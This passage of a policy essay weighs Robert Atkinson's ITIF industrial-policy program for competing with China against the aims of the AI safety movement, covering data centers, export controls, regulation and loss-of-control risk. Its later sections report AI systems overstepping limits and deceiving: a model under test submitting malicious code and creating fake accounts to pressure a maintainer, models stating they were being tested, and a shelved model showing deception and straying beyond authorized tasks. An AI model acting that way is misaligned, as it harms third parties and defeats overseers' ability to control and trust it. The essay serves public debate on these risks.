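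A lopsided recovery is not as clearly bad for Atkinson's program as he suggests. ITIF itself objects to treating manufacturing as a single block, because some industries matter far more to American power than others. Ostertag found that between 2007 and 2022, sales by dual-use and enabling manufacturers grew by less than 10 percent while prices rose by 40 percent. Employment fell by 17 percent in the dual-use group and 19 percent in the enabling group. If the AI boom is now reviving chips and other dual-use products while furniture declines, total output could stay flat even as the industries Atkinson cares about recover. To show that the boom isn't helping, he would need newer figures for those industries alone.

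If AI can raise productivity in nearly every industry, as Atkinson describes it, money spent on AI may do more for machine tools or drugs than money spent on them directly. He could reply that better software doesn't replace a missing factory or supply of magnets. The strength of that reply depends on how much of product design and plant operation AI takes over, which he doesn't discuss in his April comments.

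### Building data centers and using AI

Atkinson set out his AI policies in *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble* (Atkinson, 2026), published that February in the Ripon Forum, a Republican policy magazine. He dismissed the worry that AI stocks were a bubble and said the real danger was bad policy. He asked government to speed up the construction of data centers and power supplies, help displaced workers adjust, make more industry data available and defend American AI companies against foreign governments. He also warned against taxing or regulating AI too early.

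Data centers are the most contested item. In April, Atkinson complained of a growing backlash against them, even though the leading developers had promised that their demand for power wouldn't raise other customers' bills. In a November post, ITIF argued that data centers are not the main cause of rising electricity costs and opposed moratoriums on building them. To protect households, it proposed better grid management, contracts with utilities, and data centers that use less power when demand peaks. The post improves on Atkinson's April argument because a contract protects households better than a developer's promise.

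Adoption gets nearly as much attention. Atkinson told the subcommittees that two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and 42 percent expect more drawbacks than benefits, whereas 88 percent of people in China expect more benefits, a view he shares. Small factories are a particular concern. ITIF's *Comments to Office of Science and Technology Policy Regarding a Strategic Plan* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 56 percent of small and medium-sized American manufacturers were using or installing automation tools, but only 28 percent were using or installing AI. In July 2026 ITIF proposed a 25 percent tax credit for firms that adopt technology that raises productivity. The credit would reward a machine shop for buying a robot or scheduling software, whichever raised its output more, rather than subsidize AI developers.

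The 2025 framework calls for a national strategy for robotics and machine tools, and others for semiconductors, drugs and aerospace. It would expand research funding and direct it toward the power industries, with advice from companies. Daniel Castro, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), hopes that pragmatic Democrats and Republicans will unite behind AI leadership and faster adoption. He sees a rival alliance forming between progressives and populists who want to restrain technology companies and slow AI down.

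### Selling chips or withholding them

AI's two roles conflict most over trade. Atkinson calls on allies to adopt "a robust export-control" regime toward China and review their companies' investments there. But he also argues that a chipmaker needs customers around the world. Selling a chip to a Chinese AI company therefore helps fund American research but also strengthens a Chinese competitor, and an official can't tell from either principle which effect is larger.

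The same conflict arises over imports. Chinese companies dominate the world market for optical transceivers, small devices that turn electrical signals into light so that computers in a data center can exchange data. This looks like the sort of dependence Atkinson warns about. Yet in November 2026, after news of a plan to restrict Chinese transceivers, ITIF objected that American manufacturers couldn't replace them, so the restriction would raise costs and slow data center construction. The objection is sensible for now, but an importer can say the same about almost any product that China already dominates, and Atkinson's program would limit Chinese imports. The program would have to subsidize a substitute before restricting trade.

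Washington already controls exports of advanced chips. This fits Atkinson's aim of slowing Chinese gains but conflicts with his concern for American companies' revenue abroad. While other customers are waiting for its chips, Nvidia can replace the lost Chinese sales, and its research budget hardly suffers. If the boom ends, the lost orders will hurt Nvidia, and its Chinese rival Huawei may by then have the customers it needs to improve its own chips. The expert interviewed by the Harvard Kennedy School also thought that American policy might harm American interests in the long run. By Atkinson's account of how chipmakers grow, Huawei's gain from a protected home market could outlast the delay to Chinese AI.

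## How do Atkinson's priorities on AI differ from those of the AI safety movement?

In November 2025, Atkinson wrote in ITIF's framework for the power industries that American economic and trade policy needs one organizing principle, which is to avoid losing in a wide array of strategic industries. He rejected four other aims for that role: economic freedom and efficiency, social justice, stopping climate change, and "keep[ing] AI from taking over." The AI safety movement, meaning the researchers, organizations and politicians who prioritize preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, would put the last of these at or near the top.

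The sentence concerns only economic and trade policy, and a government can build its trade policy around industry while other agencies work on AI risk. The US government, for example, regulates nuclear reactors without making reactor safety the purpose of its tariffs. A nearly identical sentence just before it omits AI, so Atkinson may have added the item in passing. But his ambitions go beyond trade. In ITIF's *US National Power Industries Are in Deep Jeopardy* (2025), the press release for the framework, he said America's "new national mission" was to avoid losing the industrial war with China. A government that puts its money and political attention into that mission would have trouble finding enough of either for another, such as reducing AI risk.

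### An answer to Congress

At the April 2026 House roundtable where Atkinson presented his productivity figures, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction" by racing to develop AI. "I don't think it's going to kill us," Atkinson replied, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted by the office of Rep. Dave Min. He added that the federal government should "seriously fund AI safety research" because people need to know much more about how the models work.

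The two halves of his answer are compatible, because someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can still want to know why a model behaves as it does. Neither a factory nor an army can rely on a machine it doesn't understand. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from taking lethal action. A safety researcher might sympathize with that objection and still worry that the system had overruled its operators.

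### Why he discounts catastrophe

Atkinson (2016) had set out his reasons a decade earlier in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*. He called AI systems "no different than shovels or tractors" and said we would be lucky if machines became smart enough to "make us a sandwich." He pointed out that computer chips were improving more slowly and that virtually all AI was narrow, designed to do one thing well. He saw only modest progress outside deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data. He wrote that humans would stay in control even if someone built machines as intelligent as people, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe."

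This has proved a poor forecast of what AI could do. A single model can now write software, prove theorems and operate a computer for hours. Atkinson's expectations have also risen. In 2016 he thought AI would raise productivity growth modestly, and by 2026 he was telling Congress what an extra percentage point a year would do. His claim that people won't build dangerous machines has held up better as an argument, because it concerns incentives and could be true however capable AI becomes.

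On 3 October 2026, Atkinson spoke at the Washington Union Society against the motion that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. Five days later he published a commentary, "Techno-Doom Panics Are Wired Into Our Brains". According to ITIF's summary, he argues that people react to uncertainty with fear before reason catches up, and that giving in to such panics is bad for humanity. Lind (2026), his co-author from 2019, had made a similar argument two weeks earlier in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, which likened the fear of extinction to the panic over the pandemic.

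Psychology can explain why people might exaggerate a danger, but it can't show whether the danger is real. If human brains overreact to uncertain threats, Americans may also be overreacting to China, but Atkinson doesn't draw that conclusion. The debate motion also leaves a lot of room for agreement, since a person can think AI's benefits outweigh its risks and still want strict safeguards against the worst ones, as most people do with air travel.

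### Regulation as a headwind

In Part 7 of his series *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War*, published on 21 September 2026, Atkinson calls the American regulatory state a "major headwind" for the power industries competing against China, according to ITIF's summary. He thinks incremental reform won't be enough and wants regulators to adopt a national developmentalist model.

His 2024 report supplies the test such a model would use, which is whether a rule strengthens or weakens companies' capabilities. AI systems are on his list of power industries, so AI developers would benefit from the change. For example, a rule might make a developer wait several weeks while outside experts test a new AI system. Under Atkinson's test, the delay counts against the rule, which then needs some benefit to offset it. A safety advocate would want the delay because it gives the experts time to find a fault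 before millions of people use the system.

Atkinson has powerful allies on this. Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who opened the April roundtable, said government red tape doesn't make AI safer and only slows American companies while adversaries "sprint ahead unchecked," according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). That claim is too sweeping, because some rules catch faults rather than just producing paperwork. A serious accident could do more damage to public support for AI than a few weeks' delay, and Atkinson has reason to care about that because he already worries about the backlash against data centers.

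### What the safety movement wants

People in the safety movement disagree about how far to go. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

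Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a similar idea into a bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill has not become law.

Others accept the rivalry with China but still fear losing control of AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a country racing for AI dominance threatens its rivals because it could either dominate them or lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going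 as far as strikes on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and think it could deter such a race, as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and America to make more AI chips at home in case it loses access to Taiwan's.

Mark Beall, who sat on the same panel as Atkinson in April, has worked on both concerns. He was the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and later helped write a report on advanced AI for the State Department that warned of AI weapons and loss of control. At the roundtable, he told lawmakers that America could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress failed to act on key national security concerns.

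| | Atkinson | Supporters of a ban | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | China dominates strategic industries and the West becomes subservient | People lose control of superintelligent AI, perhaps fatally | Loss of control, domination by a rival, or AI-assisted terrorism |
| Main task of the state | Strengthen strategic industries | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe | Deter a race for dominance; secure chips and models |
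| Speed | Faster development and adoption | Stop short of superintelligence | Keep developing, without a dash for dominance |
| China | An adversary that America must not lose to | A country that any lasting ban must cover | A rival that also has reason to fear a race |
| Regulation | Light, aimed at specific harms | A binding prohibition | Strict controls on chips and dangerous capabilities |

Atkinson and the AI safety movement use much of the same language for different disasters. He calls China's industrial campaign an "existential challenge," and ITIF warns of "a catastrophic defeat." Many safety advocates would accept a real risk of falling behind China to make human extinction less likely, because Americans could at least try to recover from such a defeat, however slowly, while extinction would leave nobody to recover.

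### Shared ground

Atkinson and the AI safety movement both want a more competent government. In Part 8 of his series, Atkinson doubts that Washington understands industry, and the same concern applies to AI, since a government with too few engineers to judge a chip strategy would also struggle to judge a developer's safety tests. Maxwell Frost, the Florida Democrat who spoke at the roundtable, had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible guardrails in time. Atkinson responds to such doubts by proposing to build the missing institutions.

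Atkinson and the AI safety movement also partly agree on public research. Atkinson wants federal research money to serve the power industries and, in Part 5, to directly benefit companies in the United States. Work that makes models more reliable would easily qualify. A study showing that a company should not release its best model would be harder to justify on those terms, though it might be the most valuable safety research.

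Atkinson and the AI safety movement could also agree on chips, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want more American production for much the same reason he does. They would find it harder to agree about talks with China. Atkinson criticizes foreign policy experts who favor cooperating with Beijing on AI governance, and asks why America should be "the supplicant" when China has at least as much interest in the problem. That is a fair complaint about bargaining tactics, but if China does have an equal interest in keeping AI under control, an agreement is more feasible than his wider view of Beijing suggests.

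### Can the world wait for harm to appear?

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will behave like earlier technologies. Atkinson's 2016 report recommended an "innovation principle", under which governments assume that AI will be good and deal with risks "if and when they arise." This approach worked tolerably well for cars and aircraft, because early crashes killed a limited number of people and engineers and regulators learned from them.

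It works less well if AI can take over AI research. Each system could then help build a better one, and the time between the first warning and a system nobody can stop could become very short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, all the contributors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is a narrow basis for these forecasts. Even if the forecasts are right, AI that replaces researchers might remain under human control.

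The forecast matters for Atkinson's program even if it is several years too early, because his spending would run for at least a decade and his growth projection for AI covers two. If AI does most research by 2030, then before many of the new factories have paid off, the contest with China may depend on who has the best AI systems and the chips to run them. He can reply that America would still need factories to turn those systems' designs into drones and drugs, but he would have to consider which factories could open in time.

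Atkinson is also less consistent about precaution than he appears. On China, he would rather guard against the worse outcome than trust the optimists. Safety advocates reason the same way about AI. He could defend treating the two threats differently by pointing out that China has already driven foreign companies out of several industries, while no AI has taken over a country. That is a reason to think the Chinese threat is more likely, but it doesn't show that the AI threat is small enough to leave until later.

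### What companies have to lose

Atkinson's case for industrial policy rests on the premise that markets are indifferent to national power. The same reasoning applies to catastrophic risk, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage:

expected damage to the world = 1% × $100 trillion = $1 trillion

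expected loss to shareholders = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

If the release would add $50 billion to the company's value, it makes sense for the shareholders, even though the expected damage to everyone is 20 times as large. These numbers are invented, but the gap exists whenever a disaster could cost far more than the company that causes it is worth.

This weakens Atkinson's 2016 assurance that people won't build dangerous machines. He was relying on the marketplace to reject products whose costs exceed their benefits, which works best when the buyer bears the costs. By 2025 he was complaining that American executives "focus myopically on firm-level profitability" at the expense of the wider system. Executives who neglect the nation's industrial strength seem unlikely to take full account of a danger to the whole world. Founders and employees have their own lives at stake, and some take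 the danger very seriously, but they also know a competitor may go ahead if they don't.

Regulation may not do better than a failing market, because officials might ban harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. But when Atkinson faces the same objection to industrial policy, he concludes that government must become more capable.

### The evidence from 2026

The year's incidents make Atkinson's 2016 assurance harder to maintain. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts how swarms of AI agents made by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems in July. Barrett, who sides with neither camp, regards the AI executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection and the China argument as a "canard."

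The same month, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The testers had given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards, so ordinary users would not have had access to it in that state. But when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

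In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cited a newspaper account that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

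Atkinson could fairly cite this case in his favor, since OpenAI found a fault, gave up a release and brought out a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, without a ban and with little lost time. But he claimed in 2016 that people would not build unsafe machines, and OpenAI had already built the model it withheld. Withholding a model from customers doesn't remove the danger if the company keeps using it internally. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have much stronger models than their public ones and have had difficulty containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

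This evidence shows that leading developers can build AI systems before they know how to control how those systems behave. Atkinson's argument depends most on that part of the safety movement's case being false. The evidence does not show that AI will kill everyone.

### Does winning the race help?

Winning the AI race gives a country no advantage if it can't control its system. Atkinson defines national power as the ability to stop other states from acting against a country's core interests and to impose its will on them. A system that its operators can't control doesn't provide that ability and may reduce it.

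A slowdown has its own price, because it could let China take the lead. It is worth that price when

reduction in the chance of losing control × cost of losing control > increase in the chance of falling behind × cost of falling behind

If losing control of AI were ten times as bad as falling behind China, a slowdown that cut the chance of losing control by 2 percentage points would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of falling behind by less than 20 points. People who regard extinction as vastly worse than Chinese dominance would accept an even larger increase in the chance of falling behind.

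Atkinson's best reply is that if America slows down alone and Chinese companies build the same kind of system a year later, the chance of losing control of AI may hardly change. America would have given up its lead and gained little safety. A large lead would let American developers stop for several months to fix a dangerous model without being overtaken. On this view, strong chipmakers and a strong AI industry give developers time to be cautious, and safety research belongs in a national power program because only controllable systems add to a country's power.

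This is a better argument than the one about panic, and it fits his doctrine. He already accepts higher prices and lower returns in exchange for long-term strength, so he could accept a delayed release on the same grounds. But a lead only makes a pause possible. Competition among American companies could use up the time even if China were far behind. Someone would need the authority to make them stop, and light regulation gives no one that authority.
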